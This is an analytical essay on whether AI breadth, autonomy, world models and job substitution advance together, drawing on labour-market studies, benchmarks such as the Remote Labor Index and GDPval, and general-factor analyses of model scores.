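When AI does half the hours of work, output per worker can double. At 90% it can rise tenfold, and at 99% a hundredfold. However, output per worker has a limit as long as some part of the work still needs a person.

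When output per worker rises, the number of people who keep their jobs depends on how much more customers buy. If output per worker rises tenfold, a firm that wants the same total output needs only a tenth of its staff. If lower prices lead customers to buy ten times as much, the firm needs everyone. Legal advice might be closer to the second case, since many people who could use a lawyer can't afford one. Tax preparation might be closer to the first, since hardly anyone wants ten times as many tax returns.

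The effect on an occupation also depends on which tasks the machine takes. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, compare two kinds of clerk whose routine tasks computers took over:

| | Wages | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | +39% | −32% |
| Inventory clerks | −13% | +175% |

The accounting clerks' remaining work was more specialised, so fewer people could do it and those who could earned more. The inventory clerks' work became easier to get into and paid less. Nobody could have predicted this difference knowing only that computers could do many of the tasks in both occupations. Autor gave a similar example in a talk reported by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. The number of taxi drivers rose by 249% between 2000 and 2020 while their wages stagnated, as apps such as Uber's made the job easier to get into.

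In the expert survey that Aguilera Briones cites, the forecast was 2047 for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2116 for full automation of labour. The difference between tasks and occupations may also explain this 69-year gap. It isn't obvious that slow adoption could explain it, because the second question was about when labour would be fully automatable.

Taken literally, the two answers are hard to reconcile. If an occupation is just a set of tasks, then machines that can do every task can do every occupation. The experts may have thought that a job involves more than its listed tasks, such as deciding which to do today. More probably, they pictured separate pieces of work that a computer might do when asked about "every task", and actual people, such as surgeons and childminders, when asked about "all labour".

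### Freelance projects and office tasks

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) is one of the most realistic tests of AI's potential to replace human workers. It comes from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, which supplies data for training and testing AI. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes 240 projects that clients had paid freelancers to do on the platform Upwork. The average project took about 29 hours and cost about $633, though half cost $200 or less. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would find its work at least as good as the freelancer's. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

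In one project, the client wants a 3D model of an engagement ring based on a photograph, but with a stone of a different shape. In another, the agent must turn a scanned floor plan, photographs and measurements into a clean plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom.

When the index came out, the best agent passed 2.5% of projects. By mid-2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had reached 6.3%, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 8.3%, and Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 15.8%. All three models predate GPT-6 Astra.

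Some of the improvement came from better test conditions. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, note that the first agents had only an hour per project and lacked much of the relevant software. The Center's newer tests allow 24 hours, provide over 30 professional applications, and add a second agent that criticises the work until it accepts the work or the money runs out. But Opus 4.5 scored only about 4% even with much more time and software than the first agents had, so better models probably account for a good part of the rise since then.

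A pass rate of 15.8% doesn't mean that clients could save 15.8% of their money. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on each project. If it had always spent the full amount, each acceptable result would have cost

$$\frac{\$150}{0.158}\approx \$950,$$

which is more than the freelancers charged on average. The true figure is lower, because the Center set the limit so that most projects would finish within it. On the other hand, a client would also have to pay someone to find out which results were acceptable.

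It is hard to judge whether an AI has completed a project successfully. For the bathroom project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce an attractive picture, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and had no textures. The Center built an automated judge that inspects the files, and adjusted it to match human verdicts on earlier models. The judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, but it gave GPT-5.5 a pass rate of 17.9% and Opus 4.8 a pass rate of 18.8%, between two and three times the rates from human judges. Catalini and colleagues predict this kind of false confidence when AI checks AI, since both may have the same blind spots.

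GDPval, a benchmark from OpenAI, covers a wider range of occupations. OpenAI took the nine industries that contribute most to US GDP, picked 44 occupations with a lot of digital work, and had experts write 30 tasks for each. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment company prepares a customer's quote from a price list. Experts then compare the AI's work with a professional's. In a report published by the research organisation Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham compare these two benchmarks with a third, APEX-Agents, which has tasks from banking, consulting and law that come with folders full of irrelevant files.

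| | RLI | APEX-Agents | GDPval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 240 | 480 | 1,320 |
| Origin | Past freelance projects | Written by experts | Written by experts |
| Typical output | Video, 3D models, design | Short written answers | Documents and spreadsheets |
| Average human time | 29 hours | 2 hours | 7 hours |
| Judge | People | AI with a marking scheme | People |
| Best score, February 2026 | 4% | 30% | 74% |

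The 74% figure is for GPT-5.2 Pro, whose work the experts preferred in 60% of comparisons and rated equal in another 14%. In the same month, AI could therefore match professionals on about 74% of one set of valuable tasks and about 4% of another.

Brand and Burnham attribute the low RLI scores partly to the length of the projects and partly to AI's weakness with images and sound. The Center's later results count against length as an explanation, because models did no worse on RLI projects that took people longer. The models quickly finished some digital art and coding that would take a person hours, but couldn't transcribe music or try out a video game. METR's time horizon relies on models doing worse on tasks that take people longer, and that relationship doesn't hold for this work.

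Neither benchmark tests a whole job. Each task comes with complete instructions, the agent can't ask the client questions, and the client never changes the requirements midway. The RLI excludes projects that require direct contact with a client, and it can use only work that judges can see or hear. About 5% of the GDPval tasks ask for a forecast of a period that is now over, which makes them easier for an AI that can search the web. Brand and Burnham conclude that even near-perfect scores would change how people work, with less time spent producing things and more spent planning, delegating and checking. That seems right for salaried jobs, but an AI with a perfect score would come much closer to replacing a freelancer whose whole business is designing rings from a written brief.

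### When people are the cheaper choice

AI often looks much cheaper than human workers. According to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, the best models do tasks at their 50% time horizon for roughly 3% of what a person would cost, and this percentage hasn't risen as models have taken on longer tasks.

But at that length a model also fails half the time. Suppose a person would charge $100 for a task and the AI's attempt costs $3. Checking the result costs $20, and half the time a person then has to do the task anyway, which adds $50 on average. The total is $73, so the employer saves 27% rather than 97%. If checking costs $50, the total rises to $103, and hiring the person from the start would be cheaper.

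Another approach is to compare how much progress the same budget would buy from people and from AI. In July, METR (2026) proposed a measure of this called the "expenditure horizon", for problems where one can keep improving the solution, such as making a program faster. It is the budget at which people and an agent achieve the same improvement. Agents tend to make quick gains and then slow down, while people keep going, so the agent is the better buy only below that budget.

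METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two in 82 steps. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and had an AI estimate the effort behind each step. Both methods suggested that people need around 16 hours for each further 1% improvement. At $150 an hour, that is about $2,400, which METR rounds to $2,500.

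METR then gave AI agents budgets of around $10,000 per run, starting from record number 78. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements, so their expenditure horizon was zero. GPT-5.5 improved the time by about 1% and Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%. The longest expenditure horizon was about $3,300. METR estimates that $10,000 of human work would have improved the time by about 4%.

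An agent can beat people on a budget of $3,000 but not on $10,000, even though the larger budget would cover three runs. According to METR, this is because each agent can find only certain kinds of improvement, and running it again mostly turns up the same ones.

The dollar figures are rough because they depend on what two contributors remembered and on an assumed wage. METR also thinks its set-up was wasteful, with experiments taking up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, though it doubts that a cheaper set-up would change the horizons much. The tests didn't include Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5, which all came out before The Decoder's article. They also didn't cover people working with AI, which is how most researchers use it.

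A very capable agent would have no expenditure horizon, because people could not catch up with it at any budget. METR says that if this were true for all the main problems in AI research, many definitions would count that research as automated. This test is stricter and more useful than asking whether AI can do a task at all, because it includes the price. It leaves out tasks without a score, such as deciding which problem to work on.

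### Evidence from the labour market

Employers change how they hire without waiting for AI to pass a test. Some of the best data on this comes from Upwork, which also supplied the RLI's projects. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a working paper by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles, who followed 49,610 freelancers through about 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. They found that demand for the kinds of work most exposed to language models fell by about 7% after ChatGPT came out.

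In the exposed categories, a freelancer's education, job history, ratings and profile together became about 7.8% less predictive of who got hired, while the hourly rate became more predictive. Demand shifted towards cheaper freelancers. One possible reason is that clients expect a cheap freelancer with AI to do nearly as well as an expensive one. If so, AI is partly replacing freelancers' skill, although clients still hire people to do the work.

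At the end of that period, the best agents could complete about 4% of the RLI's projects to a professional standard. The two figures cover different kinds of work, since the RLI is mostly design and multimedia while language models mainly affect writing and coding. Even so, demand can fall well before AI can do a freelancer's job. A client may accept a worse logo if it is free, or may write the first draft with a chatbot and pay somebody for an hour of editing instead of five.

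AI also creates work. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours, and that clients were combining skills in new ways. Both companies have a commercial interest in this result, since OpenAI sells AI and Upwork takes a share of freelancers' earnings. However, the result is consistent with Autor and Thompson's finding that automation can expand one occupation while shrinking another.

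Layoffs are harder to interpret. The Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* cites figures from the consultancy Challenger, Gray & Christmas showing that companies attributed more than 100,000 US job cuts to AI in the first half of 2026. That is less than 0.1% of the roughly 160 million US jobs. The number could be too high, because blaming AI looks better to investors than admitting that sales are falling. It could also be too low, because it leaves out companies that cut jobs due to AI without saying so and those that stop hiring instead of laying people off.

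An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) argues that the gap between AI's potential and its deployment is a reason to distrust warnings of mass unemployment. It cites Anthropic research that estimated how much of the work in fields such as finance and architecture AI could theoretically do, and found that people were using it for only a small fraction of that. But the same gap would exist early in either a fast or a slow transition, so a measurement at one point in time can't show which is under way.

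### Wages if AI could do everything

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which AI could do all valuable work. Restrepo, a Yale economist, defines AGI as the knowledge of how to do any kind of work with enough computing power. He includes physical work because he assumes computers can control the machines that do it.

If replacing an hour of human work takes $\alpha$ units of compute, then $L$ hours of labour and $Q$ units of compute together produce

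$$X=L+\frac{Q}{\alpha}$$

hours' worth of work. Before AGI, $\alpha$ is infinite for some kinds of work, which means that no amount of compute can do them. AGI makes it finite for all of them, but it may still be so high that the compute is better spent on something else. So even in theory, AGI in this sense doesn't imply that machines replace everyone.

According to early-2023 figures that Restrepo cites, the world's computers could perform about $10^{21}$ operations per second, and a human brain performs $10^{16}$ to $10^{18}$. If AI needed as much compute as a brain, all those computers could have replaced only between 1,000 and 100,000 people. Computing capacity has grown enormously since then, and many tasks need far less compute than a whole brain provides, but somebody still has to build the data centres before AI can replace the workers it has the potential to replace.

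The long-run outcome depends on the type of work. Restrepo calls work a *bottleneck* if the economy can't keep growing without either more of it or an unlimited rise in its price. His examples include producing energy, feeding people and delivering goods. *Supplementary* work can stay at the same level while everything else grows, without becoming ever more expensive. This might include crafts, hospitality, customer support and, he suspects, academic economics.

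Restrepo proves that AI eventually takes part in all bottleneck work, while people may keep some supplementary work to themselves. This seems to contradict the principle of comparative advantage, by which two countries gain from trade when each concentrates on what it is relatively good at, even if one is better at everything. That principle might suggest that people would keep some essential jobs to themselves. To see why they would not, suppose only people repaired power lines. As compute grew, the economy could do more of everything else, but the number of repairs would stay the same. Repairs would become so valuable that it would be worth using compute for them too.

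This puts a ceiling on wages. If an hour of translation takes five units of compute at $4 each, no employer will keep paying a translator more than $20 an hour. Wages settle at this ceiling in work that people share with AI. They are lower in supplementary work that only people do, since otherwise employers would switch to AI. Wages don't fall to zero, because a worker still frees compute for other uses, but they stop growing while the economy keeps growing.

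Labour's share of income therefore shrinks towards nothing. It can't exceed

$$\frac{H}{Q+H}$$

where $H$ is the compute it would take to replace everyone's work and $Q$ is the compute that exists. Once there is 99 times as much compute as it would take to replace all workers, they receive at most 1% of income, and nearly all the rest goes to whoever owns the computers.

Restrepo argues that total wages would nevertheless be at least as high as before AGI. Any group of workers could set up a zone without AGI and produce what they used to, so the market has to pay them at least that much to keep them from leaving. He admits that this fails if production also needs something else that is scarce. Farmers in the zone would need land, for instance, and a data centre operator might outbid them for it. Individual workers could also still lose, since the result applies only to total wages.

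How workers would fare during the transition depends on whether automation is limited by compute or by missing methods. If compute is scarce, employers automate each task only when they have enough compute for it, and people move gradually to other work. If compute is plentiful but the methods are missing, automation comes suddenly, whenever researchers work out how to automate another task. People who can do one of the last essential tasks that AI can't do may earn a great deal for a while. Their wages drop suddenly when AI can do it, because they have no other work to move to.

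The ceiling depends on customers accepting machines in place of humans. Restrepo argues that enough compute can make up for the lack of a human touch, and imagines an AI therapist that equals the best in the world, never tires and is available at any hour. Many patients might well prefer it. But people who pay to watch a sprint want to see humans run, so a faster robot is no substitute. For work like this, $\alpha$ stays infinite and there is no ceiling. If people spent a steady share of their growing incomes on such work, its wages could keep rising with the economy, and labour's share of income would not fall to zero.

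## Whether the four properties rise together

Restrepo's model starts with an AI that can do every kind of valuable work. If real systems were like that, a system with one of the four properties would have the rest, and "AGI" would be a useful shorthand for all of them. This is the best reply to the bundling argument, because properties that are logically separable may still occur together in practice.

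Psychologists have studied a similar question about people for more than a century.

### The general factor in people

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. People with better verbal skills, for example, tend to have better memories and do better on spatial puzzles. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation between tests at about 0.45 to 0.50. A correlation of 0 means a high score on one test doesn't go with a high or low score on the other, and 1 means the two rise in perfect proportion.

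The general factor is a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores across many tests. One way to look for it is principal component analysis, which gives each test a weight so that the weighted total captures as much as possible of the difference between people. If every pair of $K$ tests has the same positive correlation $r$, this first dimension accounts for a share of the variation equal to

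$$\frac{1+(K-1)r}{K}.$$

If ten tests all correlate with one another at 0.45, the first principal component explains about 50% of the variance in their scores. The usual figure for people is 40% to 60%, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026).

Psychologists still disagree about why scores on different mental tests correlate. Spearman suggested a kind of mental energy, and others the speed or efficiency of the brain. But Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that no single cause is necessary. If each test draws on many small abilities, and any two tests share some of them, the scores will correlate anyway. Abilities may also help each other grow, as when reading builds a vocabulary that makes further reading easier.

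The general factor describes differences between people and doesn't measure anyone's level of ability. Ilić and Gignac point out that people at every level of ability have general intelligence in this sense, whereas "AGI" usually refers to a particular level. A group of weak AI models could have a very strong general factor.

### Looking for it in AI

To apply the method to AI, researchers make a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and treat the models as if they were people taking tests.

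In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) analysed the scores of 77 models from 21 families on tests that included general knowledge, common sense, arithmetic and programming. Three dimensions accounted for about 97% of the variation in scores, and the first alone for nearly 80%. Ilić and Gignac took 3,862 models from a public leaderboard, removed near-copies, and also found a general factor among the remaining 591. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) repeated the analysis with newer data.

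| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Share of the first dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | Nearly 80% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | About 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

All these shares are higher than the usual figure for people. On this evidence, one number describes an AI model better than it does a person.

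Epoch AI combines 39 benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which it set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. It found a median correlation of 0.73 between the rankings from different benchmarks. Benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, correlated nearly as strongly (0.68) as those from the same category (0.79).

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines the variation in scores that the main dimension leaves unexplained, which is about half in this more varied collection of benchmarks. A second dimension was borderline statistically significant. Models high on it did well at operating computers and doing simulated office work, but poorly at vision tests and very hard mathematics. A colleague who saw the results said "it's Claude", and the five highest models were all Anthropic's, while the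 five lowest were all OpenAI's. Epoch AI attributes this to Anthropic's focus on agents that write code.

The content of this small second dimension matters more to the bundling argument than its size. The dimension roughly separates working through a task step by step from answering hard questions, so it looks a good deal like autonomy.

### Two unrelated abilities that correlate anyway

Among schoolchildren, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because older children have bigger feet and know more words. AI models' scores on different tests can correlate for a similar reason, since newer models tend to score higher on both. The invented scores below are for twelve models, four from each of three years. Each pair gives a model's chemistry score, then its map-reading score.

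| Year | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10, 10 | 10, 30 | 30, 10 | 30, 30 |
| 2024 | 40, 40 | 40, 60 | 60, 40 | 60, 60 |
| 2025 | 70, 70 | 70, 90 | 90, 70 | 90, 90 |

Within any one year, the two abilities are unrelated. Half the models that are good at chemistry for their year are also good at map reading, and so are half of those that are bad at chemistry. But across all twelve models the correlation is 0.86, and the first dimension accounts for 93% of the variation, a little more than Krakauer found in real models.

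Epoch AI warns about this effect in its own data. METR's time horizons, for example, cover models from GPT-2 in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models so far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test.

The remedy is to compare models of the same generation or to subtract the trend, and Krakauer did both. Release date alone accounted for 47% to 72% of the variation on each of five benchmarks. After Krakauer subtracted the trend, the average correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.71 and the first dimension's share fell from 90% to 77%. Most of the correlation therefore remained, which would not have happened in the invented table.

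The comparison within periods, on four of the benchmarks, is less favourable to a single dimension:

| Period | Models | Average correlation | Share of the first dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

When Krakauer pooled the periods, the first dimension stayed above 90% throughout, because general improvement over time hid the growing differences. According to Krakauer, the decline occurred because companies stopped relying on size alone and began to build models that reason at length before answering, which helped more with some tasks than with others.

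Four models are too few to establish that, though it may be right. At that sample size, a correlation of 0.43 between two tests is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.9 to 0.98, and Krakauer calls the result provisional. Saturation is another possible explanation. Once every good model scores above 90% on an easy benchmark, the remaining differences are mostly noise and correlate only weakly with scores on other tests.

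Size can mislead in the same way as release date, since a large model may beat a small one from the same month at nearly everything. Kearns tested this in an Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), using 19 kinds of puzzle from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark. The average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after Kearns subtracted the score expected from each model's number of parameters.

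Kearns concludes that the general factor in earlier studies was largely a stand-in for size. The thesis only partly supports this. In a standard analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the puzzles shared. In Kearns's preferred analysis, which includes size and rescales the scores to allow for their floor and ceiling, the two largest factors accounted for 41% and 36%. But Kearns got almost the same split by rescaling the scores and leaving size out, so the rescaling seems to have broken up the dominant factor.

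Whether to control for model size at all is also debatable. If making a model bigger improves every ability, size is a common cause of those abilities, which is what defenders of a single concept are looking for. The right comparison depends on what is being inferred. The overall trend can be used to predict whether next year's models will be better at both chemistry and map reading, as long as developers keep doing what they have been doing. But someone choosing between two of this year's models for map reading, knowing only their chemistry scores, needs the correlation between the two abilities among this year's models.

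### Which of the four properties the tables contain

Most of these studies test whether different parts of task breadth rise together. The five benchmarks behind Krakauer's 90% consist of questions and short programming exercises, and none requires a system to work alone for long.

Epoch AI's collection includes agent tasks, but Ruan and colleagues tested the link to autonomy more directly. They used scores on ordinary benchmarks to predict scores on two collections of tasks that take many rounds of action. A formula fitted to weaker models predicted the results of the strongest, GPT-4 and Claude 2, quite accurately. Programming scores were especially useful for prediction. This is evidence that breadth and autonomy were linked in 2023, but it consists of only three predictions, and the models differed so much in overall strength that almost any two abilities would have correlated.

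None of these studies measures world models or economic substitution, so even if the general factor is as strong as its supporters think, it might connect only two of the four properties.

Two abilities can be perfectly correlated across models and still be at very different levels. Suppose three successive models score 50, 70 and 90 at mathematics and 5, 7 and 9 at long-term memory. The correlation is 1, but the newest model is excellent at mathematics and can hardly remember anything. If "AGI" means matching a person at both, one ability may reach that level many years before the other.

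### Reasons to expect a link

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who co-wrote the 2023 essay declaring that AGI had arrived, claims that mastering language makes every other ability attainable. The argument is that text on the internet records political arguments, mathematical proofs and historical facts, so a program that gets better at predicting the next word has to get better at imitating the thinking behind all of them. Following a proof, for example, helps a program continue it correctly. Developers can also turn many tasks into questions and answers. Kearns describes how researchers found in 2019 that making language models bigger improved translation, summarising and other tasks together, although they had trained the models only to predict text.

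This explains the breadth of language models well. It is less convincing for abilities that people use without putting them into words, such as seeing how many mugs are on a table. It also doesn't explain why a company would have to work separately on agents and on mathematics.

Long tasks may also link the properties, because they require foresight. Anyone renovating a bathroom has to foresee that the tiler can't start until the plumber has finished. A theorem by Richens and colleagues implies that a system with enough breadth and autonomy will also have a world model, at least of a world whose rules stay fixed. But neither mechanism makes AI's work cheap to check or ensures that regulators will allow it, so economic substitution still needs its own explanation.

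Epoch AI contrasts two worlds that would produce similar benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers pay to improve all of them because customers want models that do everything. Epoch AI leans slightly towards the contingent world, partly because of the Claude dimension and partly because developers spend heavily on specialised training data, which they would hardly need if one kind of training improved everything. It admits that neither is strong evidence. The specialised data, for example, might also help with other tasks.

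The difference matters most when money runs short or a company changes its priorities. Progress on coding agents would still improve medical advice in the deep world, but in the contingent world medical advice would stop improving once nobody paid to improve it.

### Jagged abilities

The phrase "jagged technological frontier" comes from a 2023 field experiment with management consultants. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) reports that access to AI substantially improved the consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar. A consultant who had seen AI do well on one task therefore had little idea whether to trust it on the next. The experiment measured people working with AI rather than AI alone, and the models of 2023 are long out of date.

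Gans offers a theory of why better models might stay jagged. Picture a bridge whose pylons are the things a model knows. Between pylons the model has to guess, and the longer the span, the riskier the guess. If spans of 2 and 8 metres alternate, the average span is 5 metres. But somebody crossing the bridge spends 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average span underfoot is

$$0.2\times 2+0.8\times 8=6.8 \text{ metres}.$$

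Users likewise meet a model's weak areas more often than you would expect from a simple average of its gaps. If the developer doubles the number of pylons, the spans halve to 1 and 4 metres. Every part of the bridge is safer, but people still spend 80% of the walk on the long spans.

In the full version, the pylons stand at random points along a line, with an average of $\lambda$ per unit of length. The average gap is $1/\lambda$, while the gap around a randomly chosen task averages $2/\lambda$. Doubling $\lambda$ halves both averages and leaves their ratio at two. Gans assumes uneven gaps, so the model isn't evidence for them. It does show that a strong general factor and jaggedness are compatible, since a general factor is found by comparing different AI models on the same tests, and jaggedness by comparing one AI model's performance on different tasks.

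Recent results suggest that models' abilities are uneven even within one kind of work. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) tested seven models on about 100 software tasks in unfamiliar code. The top two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, had a correlation of only 0.42 between their scores on individual tasks. Their scores differed by 40 points or more on 14 tasks, with Claude ahead on eight and Astra on six. This suggests that a task's difficulty depends largely on which model attempts it.

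In *Humanity's First Exam*, Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) looked for failures on 544 questions that most people should find simple, such as how many coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The top five of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. Those five averaged 86% when they had to answer every variant in a family correctly across repeated tries.

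Some of that drop would occur even if errors were random, since a model that is right 97% of the time would then get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. The size of the drop also varied widely among twelve representative models. All of them succeeded on between 98.5% and 100% of the families when they got several chances, but on between 19% and 92% when they had to be consistent. They would therefore score nearly the same on a test of what a model can do at its best, although some are far less suitable for working unsupervised.

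The exam can't show how common such failures are in ordinary use. It includes a starting question only if at least one model on a panel of five failed it, and it was also meant to collect failures that would look absurd. It also consists of single questions and doesn't test agents. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress on the exam's questions over the past six months, so the reliability of the best models is improving along with their other abilities.

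Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting models reason for longer helped much less with images than with text. This counts against the strong form of the claim that mastering language opens up every other ability equally, because models that can prove new theorems still have trouble listing the colours of the letters in a neon sign. A defender of the claim could reply that vision is just developing later than language, and the six months of progress are consistent with that.

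A newer model can also be worse at something than its predecessor. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Zvi credits OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra with solving extremely hard problems but complains that it struggles to work out what the user wanted, a fault he had thought was in the past. This is one person's impression, though he reports that most feedback on the model was negative. An agent left alone for a week needs to understand its instructions at least as much as it needs to solve hard problems.

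### What would settle it

More tables of the same kind won't be enough to show whether the four properties rise together. Each generation has only a handful of leading models, and even with 30, a measured correlation of 0.5 would have a plausible range of about 0.17 to 0.73. Epoch AI suggests finding a benchmark that measures something unusual and checking whether scores on it follow the general dimension. But outsiders don't know what is unusual for a model, because they don't know what was in its training data.

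A developer could run a much better test by training several copies of one model, each on a single kind of task, such as long software tasks for one and medical questions for another, with the same amount of computing. Every copy would then take the same full set of tests, covering a broad range of questions, long tasks outside software, and games or maps whose rules change halfway. If training on software also made a copy much better at organising a contractor and coping with new rules, the properties would have a common cause, and one word for breadth, autonomy and world models would be justified. If each copy improved only at what it had practised, the links in today's benchmark tables would mostly reflect how developers choose to spend their money.

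Experiments on models alone cannot measure economic substitution, so researchers would have to follow occupations through several generations of AI and check whether workers are replaced a fairly steady time after AI reaches a given test score. If AI scored equally well at translation and bookkeeping but replaced translators after two years and bookkeepers after thirty, a high score would be little help in predicting when AI would replace workers.

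## How progress on one property is mistaken for progress on all

Few people who announce that AGI has arrived have evidence from experiments like these. Most have seen an AI system do something remarkable and concluded that it can do many other things. Five mistakes explain many of these conclusions, and people who think AI has achieved nothing general often make the same mistakes in reverse.

### Judging AI as if it were a person

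Someone who wins a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad can almost certainly also book a train ticket and learn a new job. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel once wondered whether the same would be true of AI. In *Grant Sanderson*, he recalls asking Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, whether a system that could win gold would simply be AGI. Sanderson said winning gold would be another benchmark, like the ones AI had already passed. AI reached the gold-medal standard in 2025, and Patel now says Sanderson was right.

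In 2023 Microsoft researchers reported "sparks" of AGI in an early version of GPT-4, which did well on problems from mathematics, programming, medicine and law. This was good evidence of breadth, and the researchers called the system incomplete. GPT-4 scored zero for long-term memory storage on the ten-ability test in *A Definition of AGI*. But readers of the 2023 report could easily assume that the system had the other abilities of a person with that much knowledge, such as remembering a conversation a week later.

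When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, the economist Tyler Cowen said he thought it was AGI. He suggested that people ask it lots of questions and then consider how much smarter they had expected AGI to be. We can learn a fair amount about how a person would handle a month-long project by asking them hard questions for an hour, but o3's answers were mainly evidence of its ability to answer questions.

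Comparing AI with people can also make us underestimate how much progress in one ability tells us about another. Some people with brain damage lose language but can still do mathematics and play chess, as Musser points out in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that language models have no clean separation between language and reasoning. If that is right, progress in one is better evidence of progress in the other for a language model than for a person.

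### Taking a test at its name

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what people say it measures. ARC-AGI-3 has "AGI" in its name, so a score of 99.9% can sound like 99.9% of AGI. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the result impressive but warned that it wasn't proof of AGI "despite the name of the task". Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra took an average of 51.7% fewer actions per level than human players. That is strong evidence that Astra learns small games with fixed rules very efficiently, but much weaker evidence of how it would perform in an office, where the rules are often unwritten.

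A benchmark's name can also make a system look worse than it is. Humanity's Last Exam consists of extremely hard academic questions, and hardly anyone could answer more than a few. Astra scored 57.2% on it with tools, which someone who knows only the exam's name could mistake for barely passing a test that most people would pass.

### Extending one curve to everything

*2026*, by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, calls long-horizon agents "functionally AGI" and defines AGI as "the ability to figure things out", which it admits is imprecise. In its main example, a company founder asks an agent to find someone to run relations with software developers. The agent searches LinkedIn, switches to videos of conference talks, checks which speakers have a following on Twitter, and after 31 minutes has one candidate and a draft email to her.

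The example illustrates autonomy on a half-hour task, though we don't learn whether the candidate was any good. But Sequoia goes on to extend METR's trend, and forecasts that agents will reliably do a day's work by 2028, a year's by 2034 and a century's by 2037. It thought that agents could work reliably for about 30 minutes at the time. A century of work, at 2,000 hours a year, is 400,000 times as long, which requires

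$$\log_2 400{,}000\approx 18.6$$

doublings. At seven months each, they would take almost 11 years, so the arithmetic is about right. However, METR's chart showed only about 12 doublings between GPT-2's two seconds and GPT-5's three hours. The trend would have to continue for considerably longer than it had lasted so far. Sequoia also writes of *reliable* work, while METR's main trend is for a 50% success rate.

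Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* calls this kind of forecast the "trillion pound baby fallacy". A baby may double its weight in four months, but if it kept doing so it would weigh more than a trillion pounds by its thirteenth birthday. The analogy is a little unfair, because we have watched enough babies to know when they stop growing, while nobody knows when AI progress will slow. Cotra's forecast for 2026, for example, was too low.

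Marcus's better objection is that the curve covers only software tasks. Even if it continued for decades, it would not show that a model could watch a new two-hour film and talk sensibly about the plot. He guessed that Claude Mythos Preview would complete under 20% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, and perhaps under 10%. Fable 5 had achieved 15.8% by mid-2026, which suggests that his guess was reasonable.

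### Changing the definition halfway

In March 2026, Huang said that AGI already existed. *"We've achieved AGI," says Nvidia CEO* (Jacobs, 2026) reports that Lex Fridman had asked him when an AI would essentially be able to do Huang's job. Huang applied a much easier standard, creating a short-lived hit app, and he didn't name an agent that had done even that.

The definition of AGI had changed from running a company to having one hit. Either could serve as a definition, but Huang's yes applied only to the easier one, and people who saw the headline couldn't have known that. On another podcast the same week, Huang said he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer earning $500,000 used less than $250,000 worth of AI a year. This makes sense if AI makes engineers more productive, but it assumes that Nvidia still needs them.

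### Crediting one system with another's work

Sequoia also lists AI products that a company can already "hire". Harvey's agents do the work of a junior lawyer, XBOW tests computer security, and Harmonic's Aristotle does mathematics. Together they cover a good range of jobs, but they are separate products, and the list doesn't show that any one of them could do the others' work. Drexler would say that a large enough collection of services could be general, but that is a claim about the collection, and somebody still has to decide which service to use.

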